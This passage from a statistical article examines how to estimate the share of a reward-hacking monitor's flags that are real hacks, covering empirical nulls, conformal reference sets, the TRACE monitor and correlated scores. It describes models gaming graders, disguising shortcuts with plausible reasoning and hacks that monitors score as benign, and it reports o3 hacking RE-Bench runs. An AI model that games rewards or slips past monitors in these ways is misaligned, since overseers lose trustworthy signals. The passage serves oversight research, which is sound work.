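A 10% error in the width can make a useful monitor look almost worthless or nearly twice as good as it is. At a width of about 1.11, the fitted null accounts for every flag. To estimate the share of flags that are true hacks to within five points, the developer must estimate the width to within about 2%. Errors in the mean also matter. A fitted mean of 0.1 instead of 0 raises the expected false flags to 426 and lowers the implied share to 15%.

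Jin and Cai simulated 9,000 null and 1,000 non-null cases, all with a width of 0.95, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg rule with a 5% limit on the false discovery rate. Assuming a null width of 1 instead of 0.95 considerably changed the number of true discoveries. *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* (2026) argues that getting the null right may matter more for the share of false discoveries than modelling how the tests depend on one another.

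A width that is too large can push the estimated honest share, p0, above 1, which is impossible and so reveals the error. This happens because a wider normal curve has a lower peak and needs a larger p0 to match the height of the histogram. In the example, a width of 1.1 would require a p0 of 1.08. Efron got a null share of 1.18 when he used the theoretical null on HIV data whose peak was narrower than that null. A width that is too small gives no such warning. At 0.9, the matching p0 is 0.88, which looks plausible but would mean that 12% of rollouts were hacks instead of 2%.

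With an interval of ±2 and 10,000 independent rollouts, chance would rarely produce a 10% error in the fitted width. The greater risk is that honest scores don't follow the assumed curve, or that too many hacks score near the centre. A stricter threshold makes the estimate less sensitive to the width. Among the 86 rollouts that score above 3, hacks are a majority at every width in the table, so a reviewer who starts with those rollouts will mostly read real hacks even if the fitted width is off by 10%.

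## Can rollouts known to be honest supply the null?

Fitting a bell curve to the bulk of the scores requires guessing the shape of the tail, where the flagged rollouts are. A developer can avoid this guess by running the monitor on separate rollouts believed to contain no hacks and counting how many score high. The distribution of these rollouts' scores is a reference null.

One source is the model as it was before reinforcement learning, when training had not yet rewarded it for hacking. Its rollouts are cheap and can cover the same tasks, but they come from a different model. Alternatively, the developer can close the loophole, for example by moving an answer file out of the agent's reach, and run the current model on the same tasks. This works only for known loopholes, and a model that has learned to hack may still try to, and look suspicious while failing. The third option is to have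 people review transcripts from the current model, though 1,000 of them would take 167 to 667 hours at 10 to 40 minutes each. (Other fields manufacture their references, using decoy molecules or time-shifted recordings.)

### From reference scores to p-values

With n reference rollouts, the conformal p-value of a new rollout is

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

Suppose the three highest monitor scores among 19 reference rollouts are 61, 48 and 40. A new rollout that scores 55 has one reference score above it, so its p-value is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.10. Rollouts that score 90 and 100 both get 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05. With n reference rollouts, no rollout can get a p-value below 1 ÷ (n + 1), however high it scores.

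The formula works because a new honest rollout is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 2 in 20 chance of landing in the top two. This requires honest scores to be exchangeable with the reference scores, meaning that every ordering of the combined scores is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, and that distribution doesn't have to be a bell curve. Tied scores, which are common when a monitor returns whole numbers, only make the p-values larger.

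All the p-values in a batch depend on the same reference rollouts, so they are correlated. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg rule still keeps the false discovery rate within its limit, with or without Storey's estimate of p0. Other tests are less robust, such as Fisher's method, which combines p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. With three times as many new cases as reference cases, a version of Fisher's method meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so about 20.5% of the time.

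*Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) extended the proof to scores that are correlated but exchangeable. A disturbance that raises every score by the same amount, including the reference scores, does not change their ranking. In a simulation with 100 new cases and 1,000 reference cases, p-values from the theoretical null led to far too many false discoveries when the correlation was high, while conformal p-values kept the false discovery rate within its limit.

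They also give a direct estimate of the share of false flags, for a batch of N rollouts:

estimated false share = N ÷ (n + 1) × (1 + reference rollouts past the threshold) ÷ number of flags

In the running example, 35 of 1,000 honest reference rollouts would typically pass the threshold. The estimated share of false flags is then 10,000 ÷ 1,001 × 36 ÷ 503, or 0.71, which implies that 29% of the flags are real hacks. The true figure is 32%. The 29% is a little low because the calculation adds one to the count and treats all 10,000 rollouts as honest.

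A reference set can also help build the monitor. In AdaDetect, Marandon and colleagues' method, the user splits the reference set in two and trains a classifier to distinguish the first part from a pool of the second part and the unlabelled batch. Hacks occur only in the pool, so a good classifier gives them high scores. The user then computes the p-values using the second part. The guarantee on false discoveries holds even if the classifier is poor, because the training treats the second part and the batch alike.

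### How many reference rollouts are enough?

Each of the 1,000 reference rollouts stands for ten rollouts in the batch. The number of reference rollouts past the threshold typically varies by chance by about six in either direction, which changes the estimated share of flagged rollouts that are true hacks by about 12 percentage points. With 10,000 reference rollouts, the typical error falls below four points, and with 100, it is about 37 points, too large for the estimate to be useful.

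Bates and colleagues' guarantee holds on average over possible reference sets, but a developer usually has only one. They show that if a user flags everything with a conformal p-value of at most α, the actual false-positive rate varies between reference sets according to a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where n is the number of reference cases and ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. The relative spread of this rate is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), so stricter thresholds need more reference cases to achieve the same relative precision. With 1,600 cases, a nominal rate of 10% is very unlikely to be above 12%, but a nominal rate of 1% could be above 1.5%.

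Their remedy is an upper bound on the false-positive rate that holds at every threshold at once, with a chosen confidence such as 90%. If 35 of 1,000 reference rollouts pass the example's threshold, the bound is about 5.3%. That allows up to 529 false flags among 10,000 rollouts, so all 503 flags could be false. If 350 of 10,000 reference rollouts pass instead, a large-sample version of the bound is about 4.1%, and at least about 19% of the flags must be real.

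The floor on p-values causes a separate problem for anyone who wants a short, reliable list. When the null was known exactly, the Benjamini–Hochberg rule with a 10% limit flagged about 63 rollouts in the running example. With 1,000 reference rollouts, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, and the rule can flag rollouts with that p-value only if at least 100 share it. Typically only about 60 would outscore the entire reference set, so the rule would usually flag nothing. Marandon and colleagues recommend as many reference cases as new cases where possible. If the user can't count on any minimum number of discoveries, they say the reference set needs N divided by the limit, which is 100,000 cases here.

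### The TRACE monitor and its threshold

One reward-hacking monitor, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), already uses a reference of this kind. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) introduce it in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* and base it on the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the task. A model can hide the shortcut by writing plausible reasoning around an answer it already had, so TRACE tests how early in the reasoning the model could have earned its reward.

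TRACE cuts the written reasoning off at several points, such as 10% or 50% of its length, and forces the model to answer immediately. For mathematics problems, it samples five answers at each point and records the fraction that earn the reward. For code, it takes one answer and records the fraction of tests passed, or full reward if the answer exploits the flawed grader. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the percentage of reasoning kept. The score is 0.9 if the forced answers earn the reward 90% of the time at every cut, and about 0.2 if they earn nothing until 80% of the reasoning is kept and always succeed after that.

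Wang and colleagues planted loopholes in two sets of tasks and trained small open models on them. In the mathematics tasks, they either disguised the correct answer as a problem number or had the grader accept any negative number. In the coding tasks, they either put a solution in the prompt and told the model not to use it, or had the grader accept any program containing the word "else". To label the hacks, they checked whether the model failed when given a wrong hint, or whether its answer failed a corrected grader.

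The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 only if a monitor finds every hack and flags nothing else. In one test, a model trained with hints answered the same questions with and without them. TRACE's F1 was near 1.0 on mathematics and about 0.6 on code, compared with about 0.7 and below 0.1 for a language model that read the reasoning. When only a quarter or a half of the mathematics training data had a loophole, TRACE's F1 still rose above 0.8. Half the prompts in the first test had the loophole, so those F1 scores don't apply to batches where hacks are rare.

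TRACE sets its threshold at the average score of the initial policy (the model before reinforcement learning) and counts any rollout that scores higher as a hack. But a null tail has to show how often honest rollouts score well above that average, and the average alone isn't enough to work that out. If honest scores kept the initial policy's distribution after training, and that distribution were symmetric, half of all honest rollouts would score above the threshold. This is an inference, as Wang and colleagues did not measure the fraction. In the running example, such a threshold would flag 4,900 honest rollouts and 199 hacks, so only 4% of the flags would be real.

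Most honest scores in the experiments must have been below the threshold, since the F1 came near 1.0. This is probably because the initial policy succeeds mainly on easy problems, which need little reasoning and so produce high TRACE scores. The threshold's false-positive rate then depends on how much harder the later problems are, rather than being set in advance. A developer who kept all the initial policy's scores could instead set the threshold at their 96.5th percentile, which would give a false-positive rate of about 3.5% if the distribution of honest scores stayed the same.

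Wang and colleagues doubt that the initial policy is always a clean and stable reference. It may already exploit hints in the prompt, which would raise the threshold and hide later hacks. They suggest percentile cutoffs or a small set of examples checked for loopholes. Training can also teach a model to keep reasoning at length after it has found the answer, which would raise the scores of honest rollouts. They propose measuring this rise on questions without loopholes, but did not test any of these remedies.

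### Contaminated references and shifted scores

The table applies both problems to the running example. It assumes a reference set so large that chance doesn't matter. It again sets p0 to 1, so even a perfect reference gives 30%. A shift of 0.2 is a fifth of the standard deviation of honest scores.

| Reference rollouts | Share past threshold | Expected false flags | Implied true share |
|---|---|---|---|
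| All honest, same distribution | 3.5% | 350 | 30% |
| 0.5% are hacks | 3.9% | 388 | 23% |
| 1% are hacks | 4.3% | 427 | 15% |
| 2% are hacks | 5.0% | 503 | 0% |
| All honest, scores 0.2 too low | 2.2% | 222 | 56% |
| All honest, scores 0.2 too high | 5.4% | 537 | below 0% |

Hacks in the reference usually make the monitor look worse than it is, because the developer counts their high scores as normal for honest work. If hacks are as common in the reference as in the batch, the estimated number of hacks is zero. The share of hacks in the reference therefore has to be well below the share in the batch, which is hard to achieve when hacks are rare. The 6% error rate that METR expected among its presumed-benign runs would be far too high in that case.

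Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, worked out when contamination errs in this direction. For a reference set with n0 honest cases and n1 hacks, flagging every p-value up to α gives

false-positive rate ≤ α − n1 ÷ (n0 + 1) × (1 − α − F1)

where F1 is here the average fraction of the reference's hacks that score no higher than the cutoff. If most of those hacks score above it, F1 is small and the false-positive rate falls below α. The opposite can happen if they score lower than honest rollouts. A developer might cause this by screening the reference with the monitor itself, which would leave only the hacks it had missed.

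They tested the effect on nine datasets, three of tables and six of images, each with 100 random splits. On the image datasets, with a target false-positive rate of 1%, contamination of 1%, 3% and 5% reduced the actual rate to 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.4%. With a clean reference, they would have detected almost twice as many outliers as they did at 5% contamination.

When Bashari and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring reference cases without checking them, removing as many as there were outliers, they also deleted honest cases from the tail, and the false-positive rate rose to 3.6% at 5% contamination. Labeling the 50 highest-scoring cases and removing only the confirmed outliers kept the rate between 0.8% and 1.0%. At 5% contamination, this method also detected 79% more outliers than using the contaminated reference. Labeling 50 random cases instead, and using only the honest ones as the reference,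 detected no outliers because no p-value could fall below about 0.02.

A developer with 10,000 reference rollouts, 1% of them hacks, would remove about 36 of the 100 hacks by labelling the top 50 rollouts. This would raise the estimated share of flagged rollouts that are true hacks from 15% to 22%, which is still an undercount but a useful gain for 8 to 33 hours of reading.

A shift in honest scores is harder to deal with because it can bias the estimate in either direction. If training makes honest rollouts look more suspicious, as overthinking might under TRACE, then rollouts from the initial policy score too low and the developer overcounts hacks. But when Wang and colleagues switched to another training algorithm, GRPO, the honest model's TRACE score fell during training. Rollouts from the initial policy would then have scored too high, and the developer would have undercounted hacks.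 In the table, a shift of 0.2 turns a true share of 32% into an estimate of 56% or zero, depending on its direction. Collecting more reference rollouts doesn't help because they have the same bias.

### Negative controls in drug safety

Drug-safety researchers have argued about this problem for more than a decade. They search medical records for side effects, but people who take a drug often differ from those who don't, so a harmless drug can appear dangerous. In *Interpreting observational studies* (2014), Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues measured how often this happens by applying three published study designs to negative controls, which are drugs believed not to cause the outcome in question. At the usual 5% significance level, 17 of 34 controls appeared to affect the risk of liver injury. In each of the two designs for stomach and intestinal bleeding, 33 of 46 controls appeared harmful.

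They then fitted a normal distribution to the bias in the controls, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A new drug whose estimated effect has logarithm y and standard error s gets the calibrated z-value

z = (y − μ) ÷ √(σ² + s²)

In one bleeding design μ was 0.90, so a typical harmless drug seemed to multiply the odds of bleeding by about 2.5. The antidepressant sertraline had an odds ratio of 2.2 in the same design, and calibration raised its p-value from below 0.001 to 0.71. When Schuemie and colleagues calibrated each control using only the others, the number of falsely significant controls fell to 2 of 34, 5 of 46 and 3 of 46. They also estimated that calibration would make at least 54% of significant findings in the published literature non-significant, but they had no controls for those studies and had to assume an amount of bias.

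Fitting a normal curve makes it possible to use few controls, whereas conformal p-values from 46 controls could not go below 0.021. But it requires an assumption about the shape of the tail, as does fitting a null to the bulk of the scores. *The Fine Art of Tolerance* (Zhang, 2025) fits a mixture of two normal distributions to address contamination, since some supposed negative controls may have real effects. In simulations, the mixture detected more real effects than a single normal did.

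Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, found that calibration can produce too few false positives when its assumptions are slightly wrong and too many when they are badly wrong. It also missed substantially more real effects. They thought routine use was premature, partly because nobody knows how far real studies violate the assumptions.

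In *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2016) called the simulations unrealistic because the simulated controls all had a similar, severe bias while the drugs of interest had little. They argued that no sensible researcher would continue after seeing such controls. They accepted that calibrating a biased study loses real effects. They also conceded that calibrating each control with the others shows only that the controls are exchangeable with one another, and that "we have no evidence" that the drug under study is exchangeable with them. A developer who ran this check on reference rollouts would have the same problem, because the rollouts could agree perfectly with one another and still differ from honest rollouts in the batch.

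Researchers have not settled how closely controls must match the case under study. Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, simulated good and bad controls and found that good ones made a large difference. In most scenarios, calibrated confidence intervals contained the true effect more often, with small gains even from bad controls, but calibration did not consistently reduce the bias in the estimate itself. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches. One requires each control to share the sources of bias of the case under study, while the other, Schuemie's, relies on having enough varied controls to cover the range of possible biases. For rollouts, the first would favour controls from the current model on the same tasks with the loophole closed.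 The second would allow a mixture of older models and other tasks, but if their scores varied widely, the null would be so wide that many real hacks would fall within it.

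## What must be true for the estimate to be right?

A developer who has only unlabelled scores must split one histogram into an honest part and a hacked part. Many splits fit the histogram equally well, so the estimate depends on what the developer assumes about honest rollouts and hacks.

### One histogram, many splits

In the two-groups model, the histogram is f = p0 f0 + p1 f1. Efron points out that anyone can move part of the non-null group into the null without changing f. For any number c between 0 and p1 ÷ p0,

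p0 f0 + p1 f1 = p0 (f0 + c f1) + (p1 − c p0) f1

The right-hand side is also a two-groups model. Its null share is p0 (1 + c), its null density is (f0 + c f1) ÷ (1 + c), and its share of hacks is p1 − c p0. In the running example, c = 0 gives the correct estimate that 32% of flags are real hacks. With c at about 0.01, half the hacks count as honest and the estimate falls to 16%. With c at about 0.02, all the hacks count as honest and the estimate is zero. All three versions give the same distribution of scores, so a larger batch would not help distinguish them.

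The zero assumption is that the rollouts at the centre of the histogram are honest, which rules out most of these versions. It is nearly true in the running example, where hacks make up about 0.06% of the histogram's height at zero. When more hacks score near zero, the estimate of p0 is too high and the estimated number of hacks is too low, as in Efron's simulations.

Xiang and colleagues show that the weaker assumption of a null symmetric about zero does not determine the local fdr. The ratio of the histogram's heights at −w and w, f(−w) ÷ f(w), gives only an upper limit, which is too high wherever non-null cases also score −w. In one of their illustrations, the true null share is 0.80, but the largest symmetric null that fits has a share of 0.88.

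In the running example, about 343 rollouts score below −1.81 and almost none of them are hacks, so the developer would be right to use the mirror image and expect about 343 false flags above 1.81.

### When hacks are common

Efron assumes that at least 90% of cases are null, which here means that at most 10% of rollouts are reward hacks. But METR's figures for o3 imply that it hacked about 30% of its RE-Bench runs.

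Suppose 40% of the rollouts in the running example are hacks, with the same two bell curves as before. The monitor now flags 210 honest rollouts and 3,200 hacks, so 94% of flags are real. But about 1,030 hacks score between −2 and 2, making up 15% of the scores in that interval. Truncated maximum likelihood on that interval would fit a null with a mean of 0.38 and a width of 1.30. It would predict about 1,060 false flags and give an estimate of 69% real flags, which is too low. Central matching uses a narrower range, from −0.5 to 0.5, and would give 89%, which is also too low. If hacks were well over half the batch, the tallest peak would consist of hacks, and a null fitted there would describe hacks instead of honest rollouts.

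The impossibility result in *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, that a procedure learning the null from the scores cannot always match one that knows it, depends on how common non-null cases are. Etienne Roquain and Nicolas Verzelen assume a normal null with unknown mean and width, and let the non-null cases follow any distribution. The benchmark is an analyst who knows the null and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg rule. With n independent cases, they proved two results about large batches:

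- If the number of non-null cases is far below n ÷ log n, a simple procedure can match that analyst. It estimates the null's mean from the median score and its width from the typical distance to the median.
- If the number may be far above n ÷ log n, no procedure can both keep the false discovery rate within its limit and always find as many true cases as the analyst would.

For 10,000 rollouts, n ÷ log n is about 1,090, or 11% of the batch. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so this is only a rough cutoff, but 200 hacks are well below it and 4,000 are well above. As a percentage, the limit falls as the batch grows, to about 7% for a million rollouts.

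The proof uses a histogram that has two explanations, each with 20% non-null cases. In one, the null has a width of 1 and the non-null cases lie in the tails. In the other, the null has a width of about 1.7 and the non-null cases lie near the centre. An analyst who knew the null would typically report discoveries under the first explanation and none under the second, but someone who sees only the scores cannot tell which explanation is true.

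Kotekal and Gao (2024), in *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference*, get a more hopeful result by also assuming that non-null cases have shifted means but the same normal noise as null cases. The error in the null's width then shrinks to zero as the batch size n grows, provided that non-null cases are a minority. The same holds for the null's centre if the number of non-null cases is below n ÷ 2 by much more than √n, which is 100 for a batch of 10,000. But when a fixed share of cases is non-null, the worst-case error in the centre shrinks only like 1 ÷ √(log n). If non-null cases could instead follow any distribution, the centre could be estimated reliably only when their share shrank to zero. A monitor that gave nearly every blatant hack a score between 95 and 100 would not fit Kotekal and Gao's model.

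It is even harder to know how far off the estimate might be. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) studies confidence intervals for the null's centre when the non-null share is unknown. Even if all n cases in a batch are null, the shortest interval with guaranteed coverage shrinks like n^(−1/4) when the null's width is known, and no faster than n^(−1/8) when it isn't. For 10,000 rollouts, these rates give 0.1 and 0.32, compared with 0.01 for the n^(−1/2) rate of an ordinary average. The actual lengths also depend on constants, but an error of 0.1 in the null's mean lowered the estimated true share from 32% to 15%.

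These limits allow for non-null cases on both sides of the null. A developer can do better if hacks only raise the monitor score, because the low scores then come almost entirely from honest rollouts. Roquain and Verzelen cite work by Carpentier and colleagues showing that a null learned from these low scores performs nearly as well as the true one. According to Kotekal and Gao, the null's centre is then identifiable even if most cases are non-null. In the example with 40% hacks, mirroring the histogram around its main peak would put the share of flagged rollouts that are true hacks at 92%, close to the correct 94%.

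Roquain and Verzelen also offer a check for a particular batch. Given an upper limit on the number of non-null cases, they find all the null distributions compatible with the scores and repeat the analysis with each. If the list of discoveries hardly changes, the user can have some confidence in it. If any compatible null gives no discoveries, they recommend reporting none.

### When honest scores have the wrong shape

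Suppose a batch of 10,000 rollouts contains no hacks, and the honest scores follow a t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution. About 502 rollouts would score above 1.81, almost the same number as in the running example. Central matching would fit a null with a width of 0.96 and a share of 0.93, and would predict only 276 false flags. It would count the other 226 as hacks, and so estimate that 45% of the flagged rollouts are hacks when the correct figure is zero.

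In this case the developer can see the problem in the low scores, because the lower tail has the same excess and hacks should not be there. The mirror-image method would correctly find no hacks. But if only the upper tail is heavy, the low scores fit the curve and the mirror-image method fails too. If honest scores instead have a lighter upper tail than the fitted curve, the developer expects too many false flags and underestimates the share of flagged rollouts that are true hacks.

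A more flexible null curve only partly solves the problem. Efron describes a series of null distributions that fit the centre of the histogram increasingly closely. As the null explains more of the data, cases must score further from the centre to stand out, so the estimate can miss real hacks. Cai and Jin chose a normal null partly because a much broader class would bring back the identifiability problem. Even with the right curve, a guarantee requires the estimates of its mean and width to converge to the true values, according to *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors*.

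### Unusual rollouts and actual hacks

Even with a perfect null, these methods count rollouts whose scores don't fit the bulk, and some of those rollouts are honest. Suppose 100 of the 9,800 honest rollouts in the running example do something odd but legitimate, such as editing a test file because the user asked for it, and score just like hacks. The monitor would flag about 80 of them, along with 160 hacks and 340 ordinary rollouts. A developer who fitted the null to the ordinary rollouts would estimate that 41% of the 580 flags were hacks, when the true share was 28%.

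The opposite problem is hacks that look ordinary, like the slowed clock that one of METR's monitors scored 0. If half of the 200 hacks scored like honest rollouts, the estimated share of real hacks among flags would be 19%, close to the true 20%, because such hacks are rarely flagged. But the estimated number of hacks in the batch would be 100, half the real number.

Small variations among honest rollouts do less harm, because the empirical null widens to include them. This happened when Efron added small random shifts to the null cases. In a similar model, he called a case uninteresting if its true effect was below 1.5, and the local fdr from the empirical null closely matched the actual probability that a case was uninteresting.

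So what does the software estimate when there is no clean line between null and non-null? Xiang, Ignatiadis and McCullagh (2024), in *Interpretation of local false discovery rates under the zero assumption*, answer this for a model in which each observation is a true signal plus standard normal noise. The usual target is the probability that the signal is exactly zero. But noise puts some non-zero signals near zero, where the zero assumption counts them as null. Xiang and colleagues show that the estimate describes "activity" instead, where a signal of size x is active with probability

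1 − e^(−x²/2)

A signal of 0.5 is active 12% of the time, a signal of 1 is active 39%, and a signal of 3 is active 99%. The activity rate is the average of these probabilities over all cases. In one example, 40% of signals are non-zero but the activity rate is about 12%.

They tested this by simulating 10,000 observations from each of two signal distributions and running locfdr, fdrtool and qvalue on them. In the first, 80% of signals were exactly zero. In the second, the signals clustered tightly around zero but none was exactly zero, so the probability that a signal was exactly zero was zero at every score. All three programs still returned local false discovery rates far from zero, which closely followed the probability that a signal was inactive. They also proved that no method can reliably estimate the probability that a signal is exactly zero without further assumptions, because noise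 hides the difference between a spike at zero and a very narrow cluster around it. The activity rate, however, can be estimated almost as accurately as an ordinary average.

For strong hacks, the difference is small. Hacks in the running example raise the score by 2.65 on average, so each counts as 97% of a hack, and the estimated hack rate is 1.94% instead of 2%. If hacks raised the score by only 1, the estimate would be 0.8%. Xiang and colleagues assume that signals are equally likely to be positive or negative, but the height of the histogram at zero gives the same figures for upward shifts. Their interpretation applies when the null is known, and they leave open whether a similar one applies to an empirical null.

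### When to analyse tasks separately

Pooling tasks with different score distributions can make the estimate count hacks that don't exist. Suppose a batch contains no hacks, only 9,000 honest rollouts on easy tasks, whose scores follow the standard normal curve, and 1,000 on hard tasks, whose scores are 1.5 higher on average. The monitor flags 693 rollouts, 378 of them on hard tasks. Central matching on the whole batch would predict about 452 false flags, so 35% of the flags would appear to be hacks.

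Pooling can also hide real hacks. Suppose 200 of the easy-task rollouts are now hacks. If the developer ignores the task, a rollout with a score of 2.5 has an estimated 83% chance of being honest. If the developer takes the task into account, the estimate is 66% on an easy task and 100% on a hard one. A reviewer who uses the pooled estimate and skips rollouts that are at least 80% likely to be honest would skip all of these, including the easy-task rollouts, which have a 34% chance of being hacks.

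Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous inference*, found both kinds of error in brain scans of six dyslexic and six non-dyslexic children. He compared the groups at 15,443 locations, using the theoretical null and a 10% limit on the false discovery rate. Analyzing all the locations together gave 198 significant ones, nine of them in the back half of the brain. Analyzing the two halves separately gave 281 in the front and none in the back. He warns that a combined analysis may give "a good estimate of the wrong quantity".

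His theorem relates the two kinds of analysis. For easy tasks, it is

easy-task local fdr = pooled local fdr × (easy share of honest rollouts at z) ÷ (easy share of all rollouts at z)

In the example above, easy tasks account for 39% of the honest rollouts at a score of 2.5 and 49% of all rollouts at that score. The formula gives 0.83 × 0.39 ÷ 0.49, or 0.66. The developer can observe the 49% because they know which task each rollout came from, but they need an assumption about the null to get the 39%.

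Splitting a batch into classes does not usually raise the overall false discovery rate, because if every class stays within a 10% limit, the combined list should too. However, it makes the estimates less precise. Efron suggests at least ten expected cases past the threshold, so a class needs 1,000 cases if 1% of them exceed it. For smaller classes, he adjusts the pooled estimate with his theorem, assuming that the class has the same null as everything else. In a simulated class of 50 cases among 5,000, the error at a z-value of 2.5 was 1.6 times that of the pooled estimate, rather than the ten times that analysing the class alone would suggest.

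Fitting a separate null to each group can also hide real effects. In one band of 1,956 brain locations, all the scores were shifted upward, and a separate empirical null with a mean of 0.65 and a width of 1.44 left no significant locations. Efron could not tell whether the scanner was biased or the children differed across the whole band. Similarly, if an agent hacks nearly every run of one task, a null fitted to that task alone will describe the hacks, so the estimate will include none of them.

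There is no general rule for choosing the classes. Efron wrote in his *Rejoinder* (2008) that the right set of problems to test together is not always "All the ones the investigator put on my desk", and that his work had not settled how to choose it.

The table gives the direction of each error for a null fitted to the bulk of the scores.

| Assumption | How it fails | Effect on the estimated true share among flags |
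|---|---|---|
| Nearly all central scores are honest | Some hacks score near the centre | Too low, usually slightly; the total number of hacks is also too low |
| Hacks are rare | 40% of rollouts are hacks | Too low: 69% or 89%, depending on the method, instead of 94% |
| Honest scores follow the fitted curve | The upper tail is heavier | Too high: 45% instead of 0% |
| Honest scores follow the fitted curve | The upper tail is lighter | Too low |
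| Unusual rollouts are hacks | 100 odd rollouts are honest | Too high: 41% instead of 28% |
| Hacks look unusual | Half the hacks score like honest rollouts | Nearly right, but the total number of hacks is half the true figure |
| All rollouts are comparable | Honest rollouts on hard tasks score higher | Too high on hard tasks; can be too low on easy ones |

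## What happens when the scores are correlated?

Rollouts are rarely independent. If they were, a wholly honest batch of 10,000 would give close to 350 false flags every time. In reinforcement learning, developers often sample many rollouts of the same prompt, and a prompt that makes one honest solution look odd tends to do the same to the others. A bug in a shared environment, such as a test file that fails to load, can lead many agents to the same strange workaround. The whole batch may come from one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with its own habits, such as editing more files than the task needs. If one language model judges every rollout, any fixed bias it has affects every score. Hacks also tend to come in groups, because a model that has found an exploit for a prompt will probably use it in most of its attempts.

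Kotekal and Gao give a simple model that fits the case of the biased judge. Each honest score is

X = √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) Z

where W is a random amount shared by the whole batch, Z is separate for each rollout, and ρ is the correlation between any two scores. Over many batches, each score is exactly standard normal. Within one batch, though, W is a single fixed number, so the honest scores centre on √ρ W and have a variance of 1 − ρ.

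Even a small correlation can greatly change the number of false flags. Suppose ρ is 0.01 in the running example. If W is 1, the honest scores move up by 0.1 and the monitor produces about 420 false flags instead of 343. If W is −1, it produces about 270. If the rollouts were independent, the number would typically vary by only 18.

### Right on average, wrong for this batch

Efron studied a case where some pairs of scores are positively correlated and others negatively, so that the correlations average zero. If α is their standard deviation, the null scores in a batch behave roughly like a normal distribution with variance

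σ0² = 1 + √2 A

where A is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation α. A differs from batch to batch, so one batch is wider than the standard normal and the next is narrower, even though the theoretical null is exactly right for every score taken alone. In a breast cancer dataset, he estimated α at 0.153. That is about as much correlation as if the genes fell into ten independent groups, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. When A equals 0.153, the null's width is 1.10, and more than twice as many null cases as expected fall below −3.

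The table applies this to the running example. It assumes that the monitor flags 160 hacks in every batch and that the developer knows the long-run false-positive rate is 3.5%.

| Batch | False flags | All flags | True share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (A = −0.153) | 200 | 360 | 44% | 5% |
| Typical (A = 0) | 343 | 503 | 32% | 32% |
| Wide (A = 0.153) | 490 | 650 | 25% | 47% |

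A wide batch has extra false flags. A developer who expects 343 false flags counts every flag beyond that number as a hack, including the extra false ones. The monitor's estimated precision is therefore highest in the batches where its actual precision is lowest.

Efron's simulation shows the same thing for the Benjamini–Hochberg rule. He generated 3,000 cases, of which 2,700 were null, and correlated the null scores to the same degree as the breast cancer data. He then applied the rule with a 10% limit and the theoretical null, and repeated this 1,000 times. The false discovery proportion averaged 0.091, which matches the theory. But it averaged 0.03 in the 5% of runs with the narrowest central peak, and 0.29 in the 5% with the widest.

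Limiting the average proportion of false discoveries doesn't guarantee a low proportion in any single batch. Basu, Saretto and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Controlling the False Discovery Exceedance*, give the extreme example of a procedure that makes discoveries in only half of all trials, and 20% of those discoveries are false. Its false discovery rate is exactly 10%, but it performs poorly in every trial. They propose instead limiting the false discovery exceedance, the probability that the proportion of false discoveries in a single batch exceeds a tolerable level.

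The method ranks cases by local fdr and assumes that each discovery is false with that probability, independently of the others. It then reports the longest list for which the chance of too many false discoveries is small enough. For the example's 503 flags, the same calculation gives 343 false ones, give or take about eight. That margin is far too small if the scores are correlated, because in a wide batch the local fdrs are all too low at once.

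### When an empirical null repairs the damage

Efron recommends an empirical null here because it measures the width of this particular batch from its histogram, without requiring the scores to be independent. It also captures shifts. If a judge is harsher than usual on the whole batch, the central peak moves toward higher scores and the fitted mean moves with it.

Suppose the developer knew the actual distribution of the honest scores in this batch, but not which rollouts they belong to. A theorem in *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* shows that a Benjamini–Hochberg style threshold based on that distribution would keep the false discovery proportion of the batch itself within its limit, whatever the correlations. Any more lenient threshold would either exceed the limit or flag nothing new. This is because the distribution of honest scores gives the number of honest rollouts above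 each threshold.

A reference null can fail to account for a shift that affects only the current batch, but a judge's bias does no harm if it raises the reference scores and the current batch's scores equally.

However, the empirical null has to have the right shape. Sun and Stephens (2018), in *Solving the Empirical Bayes Normal Means Problem with Correlated Noise*, examined this shape using real gene activity from 119 human liver samples. They repeatedly drew two random groups of five samples and compared the groups on 10,000 genes. Because the groups were random, no gene truly differed between them, and each gene's score was standard normal over repeated draws. Yet the histogram of all the genes' scores in a single draw was sometimes clearly too wide, sometimes too narrow, and sometimes skewed.

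The wide distributions were not normal. In one, the centre resembled a normal curve with a width of 1.6, which would put about 43 of the 10,000 genes past a very strict significance threshold, but no genes were past it. The extra spread was at moderately large scores, in the "shoulders" of the distribution, not in the tails.

A formula that Armin Schwartzman published in 2010 explains this. For a large batch of correlated standard normal scores, the histogram is approximately

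f(z) = φ(z) + W1 φ′(z) + W2 φ″(z) ÷ √2 + W3 φ‴(z) ÷ √6 + …

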